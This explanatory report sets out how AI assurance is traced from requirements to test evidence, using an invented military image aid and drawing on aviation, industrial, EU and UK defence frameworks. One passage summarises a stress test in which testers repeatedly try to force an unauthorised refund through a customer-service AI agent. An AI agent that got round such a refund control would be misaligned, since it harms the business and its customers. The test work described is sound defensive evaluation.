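# Tracing AI Assurance from Requirements to Technical Evidence

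## What it means to trace assurance for an AI system

Assurance means using evidence and argument to give people justified confidence that a system meets its stated requirements. The term comes from accountancy, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), and people in cyber security, quality management and now AI have adapted it.

Requirements for an AI system often begin as broad statements, such as that a military system must respect the law of war or that a bank's credit decisions must be fair. Test engineers work with more specific evidence, such as error rates, timings and log files. Tracing assurance means recording how this evidence bears on the requirements, so that a reviewer can start from a broad requirement and find the tests that support it, or start from a test report and find the requirement it supports. Engineers call this ability traceability,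 and each recorded connection, such as one between a requirement and the test that checks it, a trace link. Without these links, whoever decides whether to use the system has to take the developers' word that they tested the right things.

### An example: marking protected vehicles

An invented example is an aid for military analysts who study images from a small surveillance drone. International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, protects ambulances and certain other vehicles from attack. The aid's software looks for these vehicles in each image and draws a labelled box around any it finds. The analyst checks the boxes, adds or deletes some, and passes the image to the officers who plan operations. The aid does not choose targets. If a vehicle has no box, the software did not recognise it as protected, but attacking it may still be unlawful.

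The developers built the aid for daylight, for one type of camera, for a drone flying between 100 and 400 metres up, and for roads and open country without snow (all invented conditions). The stated conditions in which a system should work are its operational design domain (ODD). At dusk or over a snowfield the aid is outside its ODD, and test results from sunny roads are of little use to the analyst. Britain's Ministry of Defence requires its AI projects to test across the whole ODD, including its edges, and to demonstrate safe behaviour on inputs from outside it (*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, 2024).

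The aid's ethical requirement is that it shall help analysts recognise protected vehicles, so that planners do not mistake an ambulance for a military lorry. Its operational requirement is that analysts shall get the boxes soon enough to send the drone back for a second look. These requirements can conflict, since a larger, slower model might find more ambulances but deliver its boxes too late.

### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

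A claim is a statement about a system that can be true or false and that evidence should support. "Within its ODD, the aid marks at least 95 per cent of protected vehicles" is a claim (the figure is invented). Evidence is any observation or record that bears on the claim, such as a count of the protected vehicles the aid marked in test images. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a main claim, through smaller claims, to evidence. Engineers call it a safety case when the main claim is about safety. For the aid, the main claim might be that analysts using it rarely overlook a protected vehicle. Two smaller claims could support this one, that the software marks nearly all such vehicles and that analysts keep inspecting the unmarked ones. A test on images would support the first smaller claim, and a trial with real analysts would support the second.

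Teams most easily leave out the argument. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, describe what goes wrong when claims, evidence or the argument connecting them is missing. Claims without evidence give unfounded confidence. Evidence without claims comes from unfocused testing, and the resulting data may satisfy a procedure without helping anyone judge the system. They worry most about claims and evidence with no sound argument between them, which look like assurance even though nobody has examined why results from the test site should hold in the field.

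The word "assurance" is used in different ways. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a proposal from the US defence department's AI office and two research organisations, use it for the grounds for confidence and call the work of establishing them the "AI assurance process". This difference in usage matters little in practice. It is more important to distinguish assurance, the general activity, from building an assurance case, which is one method of doing it, as Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) do in *Fair by design*. They use that method to support an ethical claim, that a tool for helping clinicians predict which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure is fair. So the method can be used for ethical requirements as well as for safety, where it has a longer history.

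Verification shows that a system meets its written requirements, and validation shows that it meets its users' real needs in the setting where they use it. The Ministry of Defence describes these as building the thing right and building the right thing. Checking the aid's correct boxes against the 95 per cent threshold is verification. Watching analysts use the aid during an exercise, to see whether they overlook fewer ambulances than before, is validation. The aid could meet the threshold and still fail the exercise, for instance if its boxes were too thin for tired analysts to notice.

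### Why the links run both ways

Discussions of traceability usually start with *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (1994), a study of software projects by Gotel and Finkelstein. Over a year, they gathered data from more than 100 practitioners and reviewed over 100 tools. They found that people who complained of poor traceability disagreed about what the word meant. Some defined it by its purpose, others by a technique, by the kind of information to be linked, or by the direction of the link. They proposed defining requirements traceability as the ability to "describe and follow the life of a requirement" both forwards and backwards, from its origins through development to use and later revision.

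Following the links from each requirement down to its evidence shows which requirements have none. Suppose the aid must warn the analyst whenever the drone climbs above its 400-metre limit. If a reviewer follows the links from that requirement and finds no test, they have found a gap that a list of passed tests would not reveal. Arief, Khatim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* that such gaps are common enough that engineers can rarely say which requirements lack a test for a given version of their software.

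In an example from Arief and colleagues, a medical-imaging service must not return a diagnosis when image quality falls outside the ODD. The team adds a narrower requirement that the software shall decline to diagnose any image with a blur score above 0.35. This is decomposition, which means replacing a broad requirement with more specific ones that together should satisfy it. Their tool does not count a pass on the blur test as a pass on the broad requirement. Under the default settings, the overall verdict stays "inconclusive" as long as the broad requirement has no test of its own. That strictness seems right, because blur is only one way for an image to be bad, and an underexposed scan could pass a perfect blur filter.

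Upward links expose the opposite fault, which is work that serves no requirement. One of the standard definitions that Azarang (2026) collects in *From Traceability to Justifiability* covers this upward direction, in which each element of a product "establishes its reason for existing". Suppose the aid's test suite contains a test, left over from an earlier project, of how well the software tells one model of tank from another. That test traces to no requirement. PPI's *Bidirectional Requirements Traceability*, a systems-engineering reference page, treats such extras as "gold plating", meaning features, code or tests that nobody asked for. They waste effort, but the tank test may also point to a more serious problem, a working tank recogniser inside a product that its owners approved only for protecting ambulances. Sometimes the test is sensible and the requirement is missing, in which case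 somebody should write the requirement down and have it approved.

Upward links also help people trace a failure to those who need to know about it. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) gives the example of a credit-approval system that scores 0.65 on a measure of equal treatment between groups, against a threshold of 0.80. An engineer who sees only the score knows only that a check has failed. The recorded links lead from that check to the remedy that should have worked (reweighting the data by group), then to the risk of gender discrimination, the objective of non-discriminatory credit decisions, and finally the policy that set the threshold. The policy's owner then shares responsibility for the failure with the engineer.

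Gotel and Finkelstein also distinguished between a requirement's life before it enters the written specification and its life afterwards. Most of the problems that practitioners blamed on poor traceability came from the earlier period, when interviews, meetings and compromises produced the requirement. *A systematic literature review of pre-requirements specification traceability* (2024) drew on 77 articles published between 1992 and 2022 and found that researchers had studied links back to a requirement's origin much less than links forward to code and other later products. This gap matters for ethical requirements because the earlier period is when a principle first becomes a sentence that engineers can work with. If nobody recorded why the aid's threshold is 95 per cent, a later engineer who struggles to meet it cannot tell whether a legal adviser insisted on it or someone chose it arbitrarily.

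### Other things called traceability

Writers on AI policy use the same word for at least three other things, and a project can do well on any of them without any links between its requirements and its evidence.

One is the origin of data. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022) defines traceability as accessible documentation of every stage of the data lifecycle, from collection to updating or retiring the system. The British directive calls a large part of this "data provenance" and requires teams to record it from collection until the AI takes in the data. For the ambulance aid, a reviewer could use these records to find out who took each training image, where they took it, and who drew the boxes on it.

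Another is the logging of individual decisions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises Article 12 of the EU AI Act as requiring providers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logs that let regulators check how a system operated. The aid's log might show that one afternoon version 3.1 of the software drew a box around a white van and the analyst deleted the box. That entry helps an investigator reconstruct an incident, but it does not show which requirement the event bears on, or whether the officer who approved the aid had already accepted errors of that kind.

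Traceability is also a broad principle of good governance, and military lists of AI principles use it in this sense. The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, including "Traceable". The department's *A Closer Look* defines this as relevant personnel having an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers made it and how it operates, with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". A 2021 department memorandum reaffirmed the principle in almost the same words. NATO's 2021 AI strategy combines the idea with another under the heading "Explainability and Traceability". It asks that AI applications be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods and through verification, assessment and validation at NATO or national level. A later NATO strategy restates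 the alliance's six principles by name. Neither the US nor the NATO definition mentions requirements or links from them to tests. An organisation could reasonably cite such links to show that it follows the principle, but it could also cite good documentation and trained staff.

The status of the American list has become less clear. Defense One (2026) reported that the department's new AI strategy redefines "responsible AI" in a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) describes the January 2026 memorandum behind the strategy as a complete shift from principles to timelines. Congress moved somewhat in the opposite direction with the defence act signed in December 2025, which orders a department-wide framework for assessing AI models that must include testing procedures and principles for ethical use.

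*Outlining Traceability* (2021) brings these meanings together by describing traceability as what connects records of how people built a system, and of what the system did, to the broader goals of governance. On this view, data records and decision logs become evidence only once somebody links them to a requirement that they help to support. The British directive uses the term in this narrower sense when it lists "reduced requirement traceability" among the typical differences between AI and traditional software. Traceability is reduced because training, rather than a programmer, produces much of the behaviour.

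### The chain as a whole

A full chain runs from a principle or mission need down to a test result, and then through an argument to a decision. The table traces the aid's two requirements along this chain. All its figures are invented.

| Step | Ethical requirement | Operational requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Principle or mission need | Respect the legal protection of ambulances and similar vehicles | Give planners marked images while the drone is still over the area |
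| System requirement | The aid shall help analysts recognise protected vehicles within its ODD | Analysts shall see the boxes in time to order a second look |
| Component requirement | The detection software shall box protected vehicles | The onboard computer shall process each image without a backlog |
| Measure and threshold | Share of protected vehicles boxed: at least 95% | Images processed within 2 seconds: at least 99% |
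| Test result | 1,164 of 1,200 vehicles boxed (97%) | 4,970 of 5,000 images in time (99.4%) |
| Argument | The test images match the ODD in camera, height and terrain, so the rate should hold in use | The test ran on the computer that the drone will carry, so the timing should hold in use |
| Decision to accept the risk | A named officer accepts that the aid will miss some vehicles, and permits its use inside the ODD only | The same officer accepts that a few boxes will arrive late |

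Real chains branch far more than this. The ethical requirement would also lead to requirements for the analyst's screen and for training, and one test flight could supply evidence for several requirements.

The last step is the decision to field the system. Richard and colleagues distinguish testing, which produces data, from evaluation, which judges the data against criteria, and both from this decision. The decision also weighs operational need, cost and schedule, and an authority outside the test organisation usually makes it. More serious risks require a more senior authority. Kapusta and colleagues include the same step in their definition of "assured", which applies to a system only when the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in its main claim and have also accepted the case for it.

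The evidence could be poor even if every link in the table were in place. Suppose that only 40 of the 1,200 vehicles in the test images carried a red crescent instead of a red cross, and that the aid missed 30 of those 40 (these figures are also invented). The overall result would still be 97 per cent, which passes, but the aid would miss three out of four ambulances in a country that uses the crescent. A trace link shows which evidence the developers offer for a requirement, but somebody still has to judge whether that evidence is sufficient.

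Azarang makes this separation explicit by distinguishing provenance (where a thing came from) and traceability (how things relate) from what he calls justifiability (whether the evidence available at the time warranted the release). Of the three, only justifiability is a question that can be answered "no". His opening case is a software pipeline with automatic checks that approved an AI system's release based on fourteen evidence records. In all fourteen, the field that should have identified the version under test was empty, and the one remaining identifier was the same for two different releases. The pipeline's own checks missed this, and an outside tool found it by reading the published records.

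## Deciding how much assurance a system needs

The amount of evidence a system needs depends on what can happen if it fails. A shop can launch a film recommender after an afternoon of testing, since a bad suggestion only means that a customer watches a film they don't enjoy. The developers of the ambulance aid need much more evidence, because a missed ambulance could kill patients and crew. Engineers usually express this difference as a "level", but they use the word for three things that need separate decisions.

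An assurance level is a grade, set by risk, that fixes how strong the evidence must be and how independent the people checking it must be. For the aid, the evidence might be a test on 100 images, or a test on several thousand followed by a trial with analysts. The checker could be a colleague of the developers or an outside laboratory. The word "level" can also mean the rank of the person or body that must accept the risk, which is the approval level.

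A high grade on one of these does not make up for a low grade on another. An outside laboratory can run a weak test, and a general can accept a serious risk after reading a single page. In *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, Srivastava (2026) likewise writes that independence "qualifies evidence" but "does not make it correct".

### From a hazard to a level

Assessors begin with a hazard, meaning a situation that could lead to harm. One hazard for the aid is that an analyst passes on an image containing an unmarked ambulance, which planners mistake for an army lorry. The assessors then judge severity (here, several deaths and a possible breach of the law of war), likelihood, and the degree of human control, which is the chance that somebody notices the error and corrects it in time. A table or a set of rules turns these judgements into a level, which comes with a list of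 what the developers must do or show.

It is easy to overestimate how well people can control a system when it fails. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had an automatic function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as only "major", assuming that pilots would promptly recognise and correct it. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS repeatedly. Both crews lost control, and the crashes killed 346 people.

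Srivastava's method gives no credit for a human reviewer until someone has measured how well the reviewer catches planted errors at a realistic workload. For the aid, a team could delete the boxes around some ambulances and count how many the analysts put back. A reviewer who cannot block or reverse the system's action gets no credit, even with good test results.

Whether controls should lower the level is also debatable. Inherent risk is the risk before anyone applies controls, and residual risk is what remains if the controls are in place and work as intended. In R-BED, inherent risk alone decides whether a system counts as high-consequence, and therefore how strict the evidence rules are. A good control reduces only the residual risk, which the approving authority compares with what it is willing to tolerate. This puts a heavy burden on the aid's developers, who must meet the strict rules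 even if their analysts are very good. But the alternative is worse for a system like this one, because analysts who see good boxes all day may stop looking at the unmarked vehicles. The developers would be testing the aid less strictly because they were relying on vigilance that the aid itself may reduce.

New controls can also bring new hazards. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives the example of a system that automatically detects and suppresses fires in an aircraft's cargo hold. The system reduces the fire hazard, but engineers then have to consider how it could fail and what hazards it introduces elsewhere in the aircraft.

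### Aircraft software: DO-178C

The standard for software on commercial aircraft is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as a way to get approval, and in *AC 20-115D* tells developers who use it to satisfy every objective for their software's level. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study of the reasoning behind DO-178C, points out that developers may meet these objectives with activities other than those the standard describes if the authority agrees.

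Before anyone applies DO-178C, safety assessors list the ways each aircraft function could fail, including doing the wrong thing as well as doing nothing. They rate the effect of each failure on the aircraft and the people in it. The worst effect the software could cause determines the software's level.

| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
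| A | Catastrophic: prevents continued safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
| D | Minor | — | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | — | 0 |

The rates are from the regulators' guidance, as reported by Rushby. The figure for Level C is 62, although Holloway counted 63 in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, an earlier paper from the same project. Holloway and Graydon describe seven objectives that Level B adds to Level C, which gives 62, and Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools to the industry, also lists 62.

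In this scheme, assessors set the level according to how severe a failure would be, not how often they expect the software to fail. Severity also determines the failure rate they can tolerate. Rushby explains where the strictest rate comes from. Suppose that 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failures apiece, and none of these should happen in the life of the fleet, each must occur less than about once in a billion hours.

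At Level D, developers must show that the software's requirements comply with those of the wider system and that the finished program meets them. Level C adds more detailed requirements, checks of the source code, and tests that run every statement in it. Level B adds, among other things, tests of both outcomes of each decision in the code, and twelve checks that already apply at Level C must now be done independently. Level A requires independence for more checks, and its tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

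Much of what the higher levels add is therefore a second look at the same product. In a preliminary count, Holloway sorted the objectives by whether they bear directly on the software being correct or on how confident anyone can be in the evidence for that. Between Level D and Level A the directly relevant objectives rise from 8 to 21, while the confidence objectives rise from 10 to 36. (The rest provide context.)

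Developers in other fields cannot use these levels unchanged, because the severity scale measures harm to the aircraft and the people aboard. On that scale the ambulance aid would be Level E, which has no objectives, because the drone flies equally well whether or not the software recognises an ambulance. A team that wants to adapt the scheme first has to write its own severity scale, which includes deciding whose deaths it covers.

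### Industrial safety systems: IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems in settings such as chemical plants and factories. It assigns each safety function, such as closing a valve when pressure rises too far, a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Each level corresponds to a band of failure rates, with separate bands for functions needed at most once a year and for those in frequent or continuous use.

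| SIL | Needed rarely: chance of failing when needed | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers can calculate the level. Suppose that without the valve, pressure would burst a tank once every ten years, and that the owner can tolerate one burst in 5,000 years (both figures are invented). The valve may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which falls in the band for SIL 2. Engineers who lack such numbers can use a risk graph, a kind of decision tree based on how bad the harm would be, how often people are in the danger area, whether they could get out of the way, and how likely the event is without the safety function. Likelihood and human control therefore affect the level directly, unlike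 in DO-178C.

The SIL also determines how independent the assessor must be. An independent person may assess a SIL 1 function, but a SIL 4 function needs an independent organisation.

Although each SIL has a failure-rate band, engineers normally calculate a failure rate only for random hardware faults, such as a relay wearing out. For software, they follow design, coding and testing methods that the standard recommends more strongly as the SIL rises. DO-178C also pairs a numerical target with a list of things to do. Both standards take this approach because nobody can measure the failure rate of software by testing it.

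### Why testing alone cannot support the highest levels

The standard argument for this comes from Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. It begins with the simplest method, which is to run the software under realistic conditions and wait for it to fail. Software does not wear out, but it can still have a failure rate, because the inputs that trigger its faults arrive at unpredictable times. If a flight system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for a first failure to 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

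Developers can plot how a program's reliability improves as they fix bugs and extend the curve, but reaching the required reliability can take far too long. Butler and Finelli tried this method with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed six bugs. On the fitted curve, the program would reach the required reliability after testers had removed 23 bugs, but the remaining bugs would by then be so rare that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

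Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers may make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, shared failures were far more common than independence would predict. To confirm that shared failures are rare enough, testers would still have to run the versions for as long as they would have had to run a single program.

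Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly and that testers can run quickly, though few control systems are like that. In their example, software that handles one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test takes a tenth of a second.

The argument applies to very low failure rates, and many requirements are much less strict. The aid's threshold of 95 per cent (an invented figure) permits one miss in 20, which a team can check with a feasible number of images. However, those images could fail to resemble the places where the drone will fly. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood takes a similar view of what testing can do, concluding that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence laboratory in *The Utility and Practicality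 of Quantifying Software Reliability*, finds that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but probably not practical in all of them, so standards are unlikely to require it. He warns that developers who merely follow a standard may therefore miss a chance to reduce risk where they could have measured reliability.

For the highest levels, then, standards bodies relied instead on evidence about how people wrote and checked the software. Much of this evidence assumes code that a person can read. From Level C upwards, DO-178C expects developers to write requirements detailed enough to code from and to compare the source code with them. Rushby points out that the strictest test criterion also has the unstated purpose of encouraging such detailed requirements. Testers must derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, which only works if the requirements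 branch in almost the same way as the code.

The aid's detector is a learned component, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. A reviewer can read the program that runs the detector, but that program mostly multiplies numbers, and one or two images may be enough to execute every statement. The millions of numbers produced by training encode what an ambulance looks like, and no reviewer can check them one by one against a requirement. The aid could therefore pass the coverage tests and still miss every ambulance with a red crescent. Developers also need evidence about the data, the training and the results, which the "learning assurance" process from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is meant to provide.

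### Does following the activities deliver the failure rate?

Aviation's levels are based on tolerable failure rates, while the objectives for each level all concern correctness. Rushby calls this a conundrum. Level A has more objectives than Level C, but it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should make failures 10,000 times rarer, and DO-178C does not explain it. When Holloway and Graydon wrote out its implicit argument as an assurance case, they often found no stated reason why a group of objectives was sufficient for the conclusion, and could only assert that it was. *Software Safety Arguments*, which proposes judging the software itself instead of the process behind it, cites some evidence that software from a prescribed process does not always reach the required level.

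DO-178C seems to be good at producing code that matches its requirements, but it offers much less protection when the requirements are wrong. Its defenders usually reply to criticism by saying that it works, and in 2011 Rushby could write that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to a software error. That claim is harder to repeat after the 737 MAX, although the software there did what its dangerous specification required. Rushby had already noticed the same pattern in earlier flight-software failures, almost all of which came from bad requirements and none from programming mistakes.

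Rushby also describes a more theoretical reply, developed by Bev Littlewood and others. Perhaps what the activities support is a claim that the software is perfect, in the sense that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Nobody can be certain of that, but an assessor can hold some degree of belief in it, and more of it for Level A than for Level B. The chance of failure is then no greater than the product of two numbers:

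chance of failure ≤ (chance that the software is imperfect) × (chance that it fails, if it is imperfect)

According to Rushby, nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and use heavy testing to show that its probability of failure is below one in a thousand. Aircraft certifiers instead assume that imperfect software will fail, and rely entirely on the development process to make imperfection unlikely.

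This does link correctness to failure rates, but Rushby doubts that the rates are as low as the industry hopes. Several incidents involving software suggest a real failure rate of around 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. If the extensive testing of whole aircraft accounts for a factor of a thousand, Level A may reduce the chance of imperfection only to about one in 10,000. Part of the good record may also be due to experienced companies, slow change and close supervision, which following the standard does not by itself provide.

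The reply is weaker still for learned components. Nobody believes an image detector is perfect, and the aid missed 36 of its 1,200 test vehicles (invented figures). The first number is therefore 1, and the assessor must again measure failures, with the limits that Butler and Finelli described.

### Schemes made for AI

EASA grades AI by how work is divided between the machine and the person. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI works with a person as a team, and Level 3 AI decides and acts largely by itself. The ambulance aid would be Level 1, because it helps the analyst take in information and leaves the decisions to people. Developers need both the AI level and a severity rating to find out which of EASA's objectives apply, so a Level 1 system can still face heavy demands if its errors could kill. The paper's guidance for applicants covers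 only Levels 1 and 2 and includes examples from industry. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes six levels for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. The levels measure how well the evidence supports a claim that a machine can be trusted with a particular task in a particular setting. T0 means there is no such evidence, even if the machine's demonstrations are impressive. T1 covers fixed routines within hard physical limits, under constant supervision. At T3, the machine handles a whole task within tested conditions and asks for help before it is too late, as a warehouse robot might when it meets an unfamiliar object. T5 requires a process that keeps checking whether earlier evidence still holds as the machine and its surroundings change.

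The same robot can be at T3 for one job and T1 for another, and it can lose a level when evidence expires. Yang and colleagues assess it on capability, safety, system engineering, evidence and management in use. The weakest safety-critical area caps the overall level, so a capable robot with poor safeguards can't get a high one. The scheme is only a proposal, and it leaves the thresholds to standards for each field, so two careful assessors could today give the same robot different levels.

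R-BED, which Srivastava published in November 2026, comes closest to separating the three meanings of "level". It gives each claim one of four statuses for the strength of its evidence. A claim is "supported" only for the versions and conditions tested, and a claim about a rate must meet a threshold that the team set beforehand, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. A claim is "refuted" if evidence shows a violation, "unresolved" if the evidence is inadequate, and "not applicable" if there is a documented reason to leave it out. On the invented test results, the claim that the aid marks 95 per cent of protected vehicles would be supported, but a claim that it marks 95 per cent of those with a red crescent would be refuted because it missed 30 of 40.

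Independence has its own scale, based on who does the assessment: the team itself (I0), a separate team under the same management (I1), a function with its own reporting line (I2), or an outside party with no commercial stake in the result (I3). R-BED does not prescribe the approver's rank, but when the possible consequences are serious, the approver must be someone who does not own the evaluation or the business.

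Another scale, the control ladder, grades safeguards. An analyst's check of the aid's boxes would be at L0 if the project's records only list it. L1 requires a design review, in which reviewers might check whether the screen lets analysts add a missing box. For L2, someone must measure how often analysts catch planted errors, and the rate must meet a threshold set in advance. L3 requires an independent party to verify that measurement. A safeguard against a serious harm must reach at least L2 before a team can rely on it.

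Srivastava works through one invented example, a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Testers tried 25 times to force through a refund above the limit and failed every time. The claim that a separate check blocks such refunds remained unresolved, because with so few attempts the true success rate could have been as high as 13.7 per cent, above the 10 per cent threshold. After the team added a new control, an independent reviewer made 60 attempts, all of which failed, and the claim became supported. The rules still allowed only a 30-day pilot on 5 per cent of customer requests, because there was no evidence from realistic use that unauthorised refunds never go through. The example shows that the rules give definite answers, but Srivastava acknowledges that it is unknown whether those answers are good, because nobody has tested the method on a real system and the seven studies planned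 to do so have not begun.

### The EU AI Act's high-risk class

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by their use. It bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It imposes transparency duties on some systems, including chatbots, and leaves most with few new obligations. The high-risk class falls between the bans and these lighter duties. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as many medical devices, or if it has one of a list of sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. A provider can argue that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task, but must document the reasons.

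Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life and show that their data are suitable. They must also keep technical documentation and automatic logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements are not graded within the high-risk class, so a tool that ranks applicants for a summer job faces the same ones as a tool that helps to control a power grid. The provider has to decide how much evidence each requirement needs. Independence is also limited, because for most of the listed uses the provider may carry out the conformity assessment itself. That would be I0 on Srivastava's scale unless the company used a separate team.

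As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The current consolidated text of the law is the best source for anyone planning around these dates.

The Act does not cover AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the ambulance aid is exempt as long as only armed forces use it. If the developers also sold the aid to a civilian relief agency, the Act would apply to that version, though it would not necessarily count as high-risk. For the military version, the developers have to look to defence ministries for rules on how much evidence they need and who must accept the risk.

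## How defence frameworks set risk ratings and approvals

Defence ministries have mostly started by specifying who must accept a system's risk, and have left those people to decide how much evidence is needed. Britain's rules, for example, set an approval level for every AI project they cover, but not an assurance level.

### Britain's five ratings

JSP 936 Part 1, the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, covers almost any AI that a project builds or buys for a defence need. It exempts everyday tools such as search engines and predictive text on phones. The ambulance aid would fall under the directive, because the ministry lists object recognition in surveillance systems as an example of AI in scope. In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory action and "should" marks good practice.

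Every project must begin with an ethical risk assessment. The harms it covers include physical injury as well as discrimination and psychological harm. The team examines its system against the ministry's five ethical principles, judges the impact and likelihood of what could go wrong, and gives the system one overall rating, which determines who has to approve it.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
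| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the Investments Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

The ministry already had approval thresholds based on cost and similar factors. Under the directive, a cheap project can go to a senior committee, or even a minister, because of its ethical risk alone. A project like the ambulance aid, which is modest software on a small drone, would otherwise attract little attention from anyone senior.

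The team must repeat the assessment when a material change to the project's scope or outputs suggests that the risk has changed. *The UK's AI Principles*, part of a set of training cards that the ministry's research laboratory helped to create, gives examples such as moving an AI system into an operational setting, adding a new ability to learn, and using it somewhere with different legal implications. The aid would need a new assessment before moving from exercises to live surveillance, and another before use in a snowbound region outside its ODD.

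The Ministry of Defence gives special attention to AI in kinetic effects, meaning the use of physical force, and to AI in novel and contentious applications. It tells teams to refer these, along with other AI projects, to its AI policy unit "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership". The wording leaves unclear whether that condition applies to these two kinds or only to the other projects. The aid is a borderline case of kinetic effects. It doesn't fire weapons or choose targets, but the officers who look at its boxes may be planning a strike, so a careful team would refer it and let the unit decide.

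Approval can also end. If severe harms are occurring or significant ones are imminent, the people responsible must safely halt deployment or development until they can manage the risk. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

### Confidence without a scale

The Ministry of Defence declined to provide what it calls a dependability scale. Instead, it requires confidence in a system to be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it", and the risk owner, who answers for the system's risk, judges whether the evidence is adequate. If assessors rate the aid as major, its developers know which committee to approach, but not whether it will expect a test on 500 ambulances or 5,000.

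A few duties increase with risk. For AI components rated major or above, the team should record why it chose AI over existing technology and get agreement at a suitable level. Projects with significant ethical risk should have at least an ethics manager, who may also hold another role such as safety manager, and some independent ethics assurance. The leaders of "medium or high risk" projects must inform their organisation's responsible AI officer. Only this last duty is compulsory, and its wording does not match the rating scale, since none of the five ratings is called medium or high.

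Other duties apply as a minimum whatever the rating, and the risk owner can add to them. Every team must analyse the hazards that AI introduces, produce separate data for training and verification, and demonstrate the system across its operational design domain. Images that AI helped to produce must be labelled, so the planners would know that software had drawn some of the boxes.

The ministry says it goes no further because AI in defence is so varied that it is "neither possible nor appropriate to be prescriptive" about how AI assurance should differ from the traditional kind. A single table of test sizes would probably not suit both a language model in a personnel office and the ambulance aid, but the ministry could have set other requirements that rise with the risk rating. For instance, it could have followed DO-178C's example and required an outside evaluator for anything rated major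 or above. Under the current directive, two risk owners could accept very different evidence for similar systems and both comply.

The Ministry of Defence uses "assurance risk" to mean the risk that the assurance process itself will fall short, for example because of imprecise requirements or unpredictable behaviour. In some applications this risk will be too great, and the AI must not go into service there.

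### Responsible AI officers and their annual statements

Each of the main organisations within the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) to ensure that its AI projects have appropriate assurance. Each organisation's board must also send the second permanent secretary an annual Statement of AI Ethical Assurance, backed by "appropriate, auditable evidence". When a system moves between organisations, for instance from a laboratory to the Army, the receiving organisation's RAISO must understand and accept the risk of using it. If the AI comes from abroad, the officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy.

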